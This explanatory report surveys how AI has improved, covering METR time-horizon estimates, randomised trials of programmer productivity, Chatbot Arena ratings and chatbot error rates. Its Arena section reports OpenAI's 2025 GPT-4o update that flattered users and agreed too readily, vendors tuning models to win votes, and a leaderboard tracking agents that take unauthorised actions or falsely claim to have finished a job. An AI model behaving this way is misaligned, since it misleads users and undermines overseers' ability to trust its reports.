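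To see what had improved, the researchers read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures aren't quite comparable, because o1 could do many of the easier tasks and its failures came from harder ones.

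METR's tasks are tidier than most programming work, with clear instructions and a program to check the answer. METR therefore rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their scores rose at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This is some evidence that the trend also holds for messier work, though a computer could score even the tasks in the messier half.

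In a check against SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, while METR's own tasks gave 143 days for models released in 2024. This may be because SWE-bench's time estimates assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. That could make easy tasks look too short relative to hard ones, which would make growth look faster. The choice of tasks, and of whose time is used to measure them, can therefore change the doubling time by a factor of two.

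### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, which made relatively little difference, and estimated new time horizons for 14 models. The table shows six of these horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

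| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

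The new estimates mostly fall inside the old intervals, but they are lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days on the new tasks, down from 165 on the original ones. For models released since 2024, it is 89 days, down from 109. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

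Since 2019 the doubling time was still 196 days, but that figure uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't run those models on the new tasks. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at 131 days and about seventeenfold at 89 days.

Two rows of the table provide a rough check on these numbers. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of 91, or about 6.5 doublings. The two models were released 986 days apart, so each doubling took about 151 days.

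That is slower than METR's 131 days for the same period because METR fits a line through all the leading models, while this calculation uses only the first and last. GPT-4 was well ahead of the trend when it came out, and the November 2023 version, released eight months later, was hardly better, at 3.6 minutes. A line fitted to all the models therefore starts below the first GPT-4 and rises more steeply. Starting from the November 2023 version instead gives almost the same number of doublings in 749 days, or about 116 days each. Moving the starting point by eight months changes the answer by more than a month, which is a good reason to distrust any doubling time based on two models.

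### When models outgrow the tasks

The added long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval had been 4.4 times its estimate, and this fell to 2.3 times in Time Horizon 1.1. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26. Paying several experts to spend a day or more on the same problem is expensive, especially when some of them will fail.

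The original set had few tasks even at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, points out that it contained only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon by training it for such contests, without making it much better at ordinary programming.

By February 2026 the best models were close to the top of the new task set as well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, though with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

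The interval was so wide because a horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, and METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point to locate it. When a model passes nearly every task, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. A few more failures on the longest tasks would lower the estimate a lot, and a few more successes would raise it even more. Opus 4.6's lower bound of 5.3 hours is about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The newer model was probably better, but its horizon could have more than doubled or barely changed.

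METR acknowledged the problem in its *February 2026 progress report*, explaining that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken contractors eight hours or less. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

A month later, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Mythos 5, Anthropic's next model in that line. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged the model to be roughly on trend. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability because it didn't have enough hard tasks.

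### How far errors in the human times matter

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human times it is based on. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while treating those times as uncertain. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon could then be anywhere from about 2.3 to 12.3 hours.

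This kind of error doesn't change the doubling time, which depends on the ratios between horizons. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

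Statisticians have also pointed out that a task that takes people ten times longer isn't always much harder for a model. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks, replacing this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve. The curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's approach did.

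The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. About three of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 fall between 3.5 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially, but some of the steep climb after 2023 may have come from tasks of different lengths being about equally difficult for the models.

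### Time Horizon 2

METR published a new task set, Time Horizon 2, on 20 November 2026 to address the shortage of hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as part of a wider set of tests of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier set.

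The doubling time is now 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is much shorter than the original seven months and falls between the two recent figures from Time Horizon 1.1, which are 131 days for growth since 2023 and 89 days for growth since 2024. At this rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The shorter doubling time could reflect faster progress, different tasks or both.

Projections of future horizons still depend heavily on the starting estimate. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026 and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a frontier model in late November would have a horizon of about 74 hours, or nearly two working weeks. Starting from the low and high ends of Opus 4.6's interval instead gives a range of 33 to about 410 hours. Knowing the doubling time exactly wouldn't narrow that range.

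A quoted doubling time is also ambiguous unless its version is stated. The original chart's finding, in March 2025, was seven months. Newsroom America gives it as four months, which is close to the Time Horizon 1.1 figure for models since 2023.

### Other kinds of work

These horizons are mainly for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In July 2025 METR estimated horizons on nine benchmarks in areas including scientific reasoning, maths, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The growth rates were generally similar to the original seven-month doubling time, but the lengths of the horizons were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so the same model could have a horizon of hours on one kind of task and seconds on another. In the November update, models were still weaker on tasks that called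 for judgement than on coding.

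## Do programmers get more done with AI, and can they tell?

A time horizon describes what a model can do on its own, but programmers mostly work alongside the model. They have to write the instructions, wait for the result, check it and fix it, so even a capable model can slow them down. Since 2022 researchers have run randomised trials to measure the effect. In one, programmers with AI finished in less than half the time, and in another they took about a fifth longer. Programmers underestimated how much AI had helped them in the first trial and greatly overestimated it in the second.

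### Copilot on a small task and in three companies

In May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran one of the earliest trials (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They hired 95 freelance programmers and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The researchers gave Copilot to 45 of them at random, and the other 50 could still search the web. They timed each programmer until the program passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could read in advance, and paid faster programmers more.

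Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, so the Copilot group needed 55.8% less time. People usually quote this as "56% faster", but taking 56% less time means working more than twice as fast. The estimate was rough because there were so few participants, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

Afterwards, the participants who had used Copilot estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average. Those who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot gave the same average estimate for how much it would have raised theirs. Using the tool for an hour or so apparently did little to change what people believed about it.

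Writing a small web server isn't much like a programmer's normal work, and three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Even so, their result is the most repeated productivity figure in the literature covered by *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. The review also reports that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain. For example, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does AI impact development speed* that developers at a large company were about 21% faster with AI.

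*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) looked at everyday work instead. Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot in 2022 or 2023. Among the 4,867 developers studied, those who used it completed about 26% more pull requests per week.

Many developers who could have used Copilot didn't, so simply comparing the groups with and without early access would have understated its effect on users. The researchers in effect divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in the share of developers who used Copilot. If early access raised a group's output by 10% and led 40% of its members to start using Copilot, the estimated effect would be a 25% increase in output per user.

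This makes the result noisy. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Cui and colleagues left out another Accenture trial, which a large layoff had disrupted. Including it would lower the combined figure to 21%.

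Microsoft also had trouble keeping its control group. Developers without Copilot heard about AI coding tools and asked for access, so the company ended the trial earlier than planned, in April 2023.

### METR's trial in early 2025

METR designed its trial to avoid two weaknesses in this earlier work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a basic web server probably resembles a lot of code in a model's training data, so testing programmers on one can overstate how much AI helps. Counting pull requests can also mislead, because a programmer with AI might split the same work into more of them. METR therefore used real work, and the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it.

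The 16 developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a random draw with even odds determined whether they could use it. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and developers could use AI on 136 of them.

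When they had the choice, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. METR's measure was the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

METR found that the developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. METR corrected for this using estimates the developers had made in advance.

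The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had done so by 20%. A task that takes an hour without AI would take 46 minutes with it by their forecast, 48 by their later estimate and 71 by the measured effect. Outside experts were even further off, with the 34 economists METR asked predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

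The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

### Why AI slowed them down

The developers were slower with AI even though they were free not to use it. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism was part of the reason, since developers who believe AI is saving them time will keep using it when it isn't. They examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, but they regard this part of the study as speculative because it had only 16 developers.

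Much of the lost time went on output that wasn't good enough. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and some spent a long time on one before discarding it. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up when they had AI, but they spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the model's work and 4% waiting for it.

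The developers were also hard to help because they knew their projects so well. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they rated their experience highly. Much of what they knew wasn't written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still load. AI was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer estimated that it saved three hours when he or she first tried to use Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project's history.

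The time-horizon results make the slowdown less surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about an hour, measured by how long the work would take a newcomer. If newcomers to these projects were 5 to 18 times slower than the regular developers, as they were on METR's own code, a two-hour task in the trial would take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, far longer than the model's horizon.

Domenic Denicola did 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI. Since 2012 he has maintained jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser. He wrote that Cursor's agent was surprisingly bad at matching the project's style. When he asked it to write large numbers of tests, it ignored simple conventions that it could have copied from neighbouring files. After he had put a lot of work into the instructions, it would write three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong in some bizarre way, and he would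 have to start a new session.

In another task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that didn't exist in the official web standard, even after Denicola objected. The model was following the pattern of older parts of the standard, which had similar constants.

His account also suggests why the work felt faster. Getting the agent to do a repetitive job with as little help as possible was a kind of game, and more engaging than typing out similar code himself, but he doesn't think it was quicker. On the tasks without AI, he started the screen recording and coded without distractions.

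Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial, and a common objection is that they didn't know how to use the tools. Denicola, who had little experience with agents himself, doubts that this mattered much because he found agent mode easy to learn. His view is consistent with METR's data, in which developers who had used Cursor before had a similar slowdown and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

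The small number of people is a more serious limitation. An independent reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated what repeats of the trial would find if results varied as much as they do in medicine and economics. It gave a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows such developers down on average. A single repeat could plausibly find that they take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI. METR warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

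### The follow-up

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were already widely used. The 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
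|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In this table, a minus sign means the work took less time. METR's post describes the new results as "a speedup of -18%", which could be read as a slowdown. Denicola's essay uses the opposite sign, giving the early-2025 interval as −40% to −2%, where minus means slower.

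Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains that people were nevertheless sharing the 18% as a proven productivity gain. METR itself had said the data were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

The main reason was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

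Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them but doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be only about 8%. Losing the most enthusiastic developers has a similar effect. For this reason, METR thinks that its figures probably understate the benefit and that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. It describes the data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

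The time spent on each task had become harder to measure. In the first trial, developers mostly worked on one task at a time. Denicola wrote afterwards that to be as productive as possible, he would run agents on all nine of his AI tasks at once and review their code as it arrived. By the second trial, some developers were working roughly this way. If a programmer starts an agent on one task and works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, it isn't obvious how many of those minutes should count towards the first task.

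Some developers told METR that they wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the quality of finished tasks wasn't always the same.

### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

In February, METR listed several possible new study designs, including one in which everyone does the same task. It tried a version of this in a pilot published in November. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares people randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 with people assigned to use the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants didn't have to give up AI, and they couldn't hold back the tasks on which it helped most.

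The participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of texts. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached after eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

The 1.8 is a ratio of the human time needed to reach the same result. It doesn't mean that the scripts ended up 1.8 times faster, or that people with Fable 5 would finish every job in 55% of the time. The pilot covered only one task, which suited an agent because it can change the script, time it and try again. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies. Still, the difference is large for two models from the same year, and it comes from measured performance rather than people's impressions.

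Because every group used AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Programmers now resist trials that make that comparison, so trials of newer models may increasingly have to use older models as the baseline.

### Estimating effort from finished code

Another approach is to estimate how long existing code would have taken to write without AI. Epoch AI did this for the public repository of OpenAI's Codex agent, whose developers would be expected to use AI heavily. It examined pull requests from April 2025 to mid-June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors.

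Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read each pull request and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to make the same change by hand. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, split it evenly across the days on which the contributor saved work on that change, and added up each person's hours for each day. A total above 24 hours means the person produced more that day than anyone could have by hand.

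| Period | Days of work counted | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–mid-June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of such days rose from 2.0% to 8.2% in a year, though the starting figure comes from only two days out of 101. The rise began in early 2026. At the end of the period, about three-quarters of working days still came out below 12 hours.

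The estimates are rough. The three models mostly ranked the changes by size in the same order, but on a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were too high by the same factor, many of the 24-hour days would disappear, although a constant error couldn't produce the upward trend. The dates are uncertain too. Someone who worked on a change for three days but saved it only on the last would appear to have done everything in one day.

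Epoch AI emphasises that even perfect estimates would give only an upper limit on the time saved, because programmers with AI build things they would otherwise have skipped. If an engineer spends an hour with an agent making a tool that would take 20 hours by hand, the calculated saving is 19 hours. But if the tool was merely nice to have, the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on it, and its real value may be closer to the hour spent making it.

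METR separates three kinds of uplift, which can differ greatly: the gain on the tasks people did before AI, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. For example, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone gave individual researchers at the company an uplift of more than two times.

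## How much better have general chat models become for their users?

Most AI users aren't programmers. They ask a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office, plan a holiday or suggest a reply to a difficult email. In blind comparisons, users would probably prefer today's best chat model to the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at least three-quarters of the time. But chatbots still get simple factual questions wrong, and users have become harder to please.

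### From a text box to an assistant

ChatGPT's first users typed a question and got text back. The chatbot couldn't look anything up, open a file or remember earlier conversations. The table gives an early date for six changes that users would have noticed.

| Date | Change | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Web search | Microsoft's Bing chatbot searches the web before answering |
| May 2023 | Longer documents | Anthropic's Claude takes in about 75,000 words at once |
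| September 2023 | Images and voice | ChatGPT answers questions about photographs and holds spoken conversations |
| February 2024 | Memory | ChatGPT starts to carry details from one conversation to the next |
| September 2024 | Step-by-step reasoning | OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem before answering |
| July 2025 | Acting on the user's accounts | ChatGPT's agent mode uses websites where the user has logged in |

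Most of these improved a lot after they first appeared. ChatGPT's memory was limited to saved details until April 2025, when it began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. According to LM Market Cap's *GPT-4 (older v0314)*, the first GPT-4 could take in 8,192 tokens. That is roughly 6,000 words, so users had to paste long reports in pieces. In February 2024 Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens.

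A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, so it can notice a mistake and try something else. The user waits longer but gets better answers to hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing scores about 25%, Epoch AI lists scores of 31% for GPT-4 in June 2023 and 49% for GPT-4o in May 2024. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, was hardly better at 50%, but the full o1 reached 76% in December 2024 and GPT-5 reached 85% in August 2025.

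Few everyday questions are that difficult, though, and a model can be excellent at physics and still write emails that nobody wants to send.

### How blind votes become a rating

The largest public record of what users prefer comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls it a tie or says both are bad, and only afterwards sees which models wrote them.

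*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported on the site's first 240,000 votes and found that visitors mostly agreed with expert raters. By 22 November 2026 the site had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. Each model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

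P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of the votes, not counting ties. With a 200-point lead, A should win about 76%, and with a 400-point lead, about 91%.

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. This works even for two models that voters never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, then A is 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C.

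### A 2026 model against its predecessors

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the November 2026 leaderboard with 1,527 points. The first GPT-4 ranked 307th. The page doesn't show its score, but it ranked below Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points. Gemini therefore leads GPT-4 by at least 222 points, so it should beat GPT-4 at least 78% of the time.

The original ChatGPT is even further behind Gemini. Its closest relative in the early votes is GPT-3.5-turbo, and Arena reported in May 2023 that GPT-4 won 79% of its matches against that model, excluding ties. Gemini's odds against GPT-4 are about 3.6 to 1, and GPT-4's odds against GPT-3.5-turbo were about 3.8 to 1. Under the formula, multiplying these odds implies that Gemini would beat GPT-3.5-turbo with odds of about 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time.

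The second link is weak, because the whole site had only 13,000 votes at the time. A later version of GPT-3.5 now ranks 39 places below the first GPT-4, so the true gap may be smaller. Published ratings lead to a similar estimate. According to Arena, the average rating of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500, and a 500-point lead would mean winning 95% of votes. But Arena has changed its methods since 2023, so points from different years aren't quite comparable.

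*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three strong assumptions that the Bradley–Terry model needs for any such chain: the votes must be a fair sample of each model's performance, preferences must be consistent along the chain, and matches must link all the models, directly or through other models. Indirect links may still give a misleading rating. In 2023 the March version of GPT-4 had a higher rating than the June version. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives several possible reasons, including that visitors preferred the March version, or that the comparison was unfair because the March version had no matches against models added after July. The organisers put the March version back online to collect more votes.

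The chain also depends on people asking the same sort of question throughout. If visitors mostly asked for poems in 2023 but mostly upload spreadsheets in 2026, for example, a model could win its 2026 matches without being any better at poems. Its predicted win rate against a 2023 model would then be wrong for someone who wants a poem.

Recent gains look smaller. In about October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* had Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place with 1,451 points. If the scale has stayed the same, the leader of November 2026 would beat it about 61% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has 1,503 points, while Claude Fable 5.2, released nine months later and far better at coding, has 1,502. This may be because Arena voters don't ask many questions on which the newest models are better.

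### Voters became harder to please

A win rate also doesn't measure whether the winning answer was any good, but "both are bad" votes do, roughly. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used them to study how standards changed. It examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, so any change in the verdicts had to come from something other than changes to the models.

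For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both years, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, voters picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start, so the rise wasn't due to careless voting.

Adjusting for the language, topic and difficulty of the questions barely changed the result, so a shift to harder questions probably doesn't explain it. The rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy, single-question conversations in English. The public data contain only labels for each question, not the text, so the researchers couldn't fully check whether the questions had changed.

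They also tracked individual voters by internet address, though several people may share one. Votes from the same address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived, presumably because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere.

The two trends almost cancelled out. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. This is a reason to be careful with complaints that a chatbot has got worse, which were common when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Companies do sometimes change a model in ways that users dislike, though.

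### Choosing the best of 27

Singh and colleagues' main complaint was that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only one score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release in April 2025. Every rating includes some luck, so the highest of 27 is probably too high.

To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the same model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper is less clear about how much a company could gain from testing many versions, giving the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

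LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation had nothing to do with real Arena data. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% was too low because it left out models such as Llama. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

LMArena added that it publishes only the score of the version a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, was disappointed by this because a company could still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest.

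Companies can still test several versions privately, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). But since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model gets enough votes after its release. Those votes should correct a score that was high by luck. They don't stop a company from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters, or from training on the voters' questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

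These problems matter more for the order of the top models, where 34 points separate first place from fifteenth, than for the change since 2023. Even if Gemini 4 Carbon's rating were 50 points too high, the model would still beat the first GPT-4 at least 73% of the time.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Another objection is that voters reward answers for looking good. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to people, and Arena's organisers said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Surge AI, which has an interest in the matter because it sells human ratings of AI answers, says it asked Maverick for the time and got bullet points, bold text and emojis. The company reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that made up a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*.

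Arena's remedy, called style control, adds terms to the rating formula for differences in length and formatting, such as headings and lists. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of votes. Without the correction, it would be rated about 70 points higher. If extra length alone gives that much of an advantage across the site's votes, the new term accounts for it and the two models get equal ratings. The correction can change the rankings. In April 2025, xAI's Grok-3 was second overall but fifth with style control, according to leaderboard data on Hugging Face.

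Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes similar corrections for other biases, including a preference in some votes for the answer on the left. But a correction for length treats padding the same way as a fuller explanation that deserved to win, and it doesn't adjust for tone.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

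In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had begun training partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The updated model did well in the company's usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

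This failure is more worrying than extra bullet points. People may at first prefer an answer that praises their business plan but regret taking the advice a month later, and neither a thumbs-up nor an Arena vote records that regret.

### Wrong answers in 2026

OpenAI warned in 2022 that ChatGPT could give wrong answers that sounded right, and this is still a problem. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting in the US midterm elections. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported that 14% of the answers they gave in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

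Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study of news questions by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, also found frequent errors. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing: 31% of answers had serious faults such as missing or misleading references. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%.

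The two studies used different questions and tested different models, so they can't show whether errors became rarer between 2025 and 2026. They can't be fairly compared with 2022 either, because ChatGPT declined to answer many questions about current events at the time. Web search lets chatbots attempt those questions, but it can return a genuine page that is out of date, such as one with last year's deadline.

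Arena votes are a poor way to catch this sort of mistake. Someone who asks when voter registration closes usually doesn't know the answer, so a wrong date in a clear, friendly reply may well win the vote. Mistakes can also do more harm once a chatbot can act on a user's accounts, because a wrong date could end up in a calendar or an email. In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate leaderboard for agents that tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a job.

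## How good are AI short stories and poems, according to readers and writers?

Ordinary readers often can't tell AI stories of about a page from human ones, and in several studies they rated the AI stories higher. Trained writers have been more critical. In a large study of both groups, the writers strongly preferred human work until the researchers trained a model on the books of the author it was imitating. Most of this evidence comes from very short texts, and much of it from models released in 2024 or earlier.

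### The models of 2023

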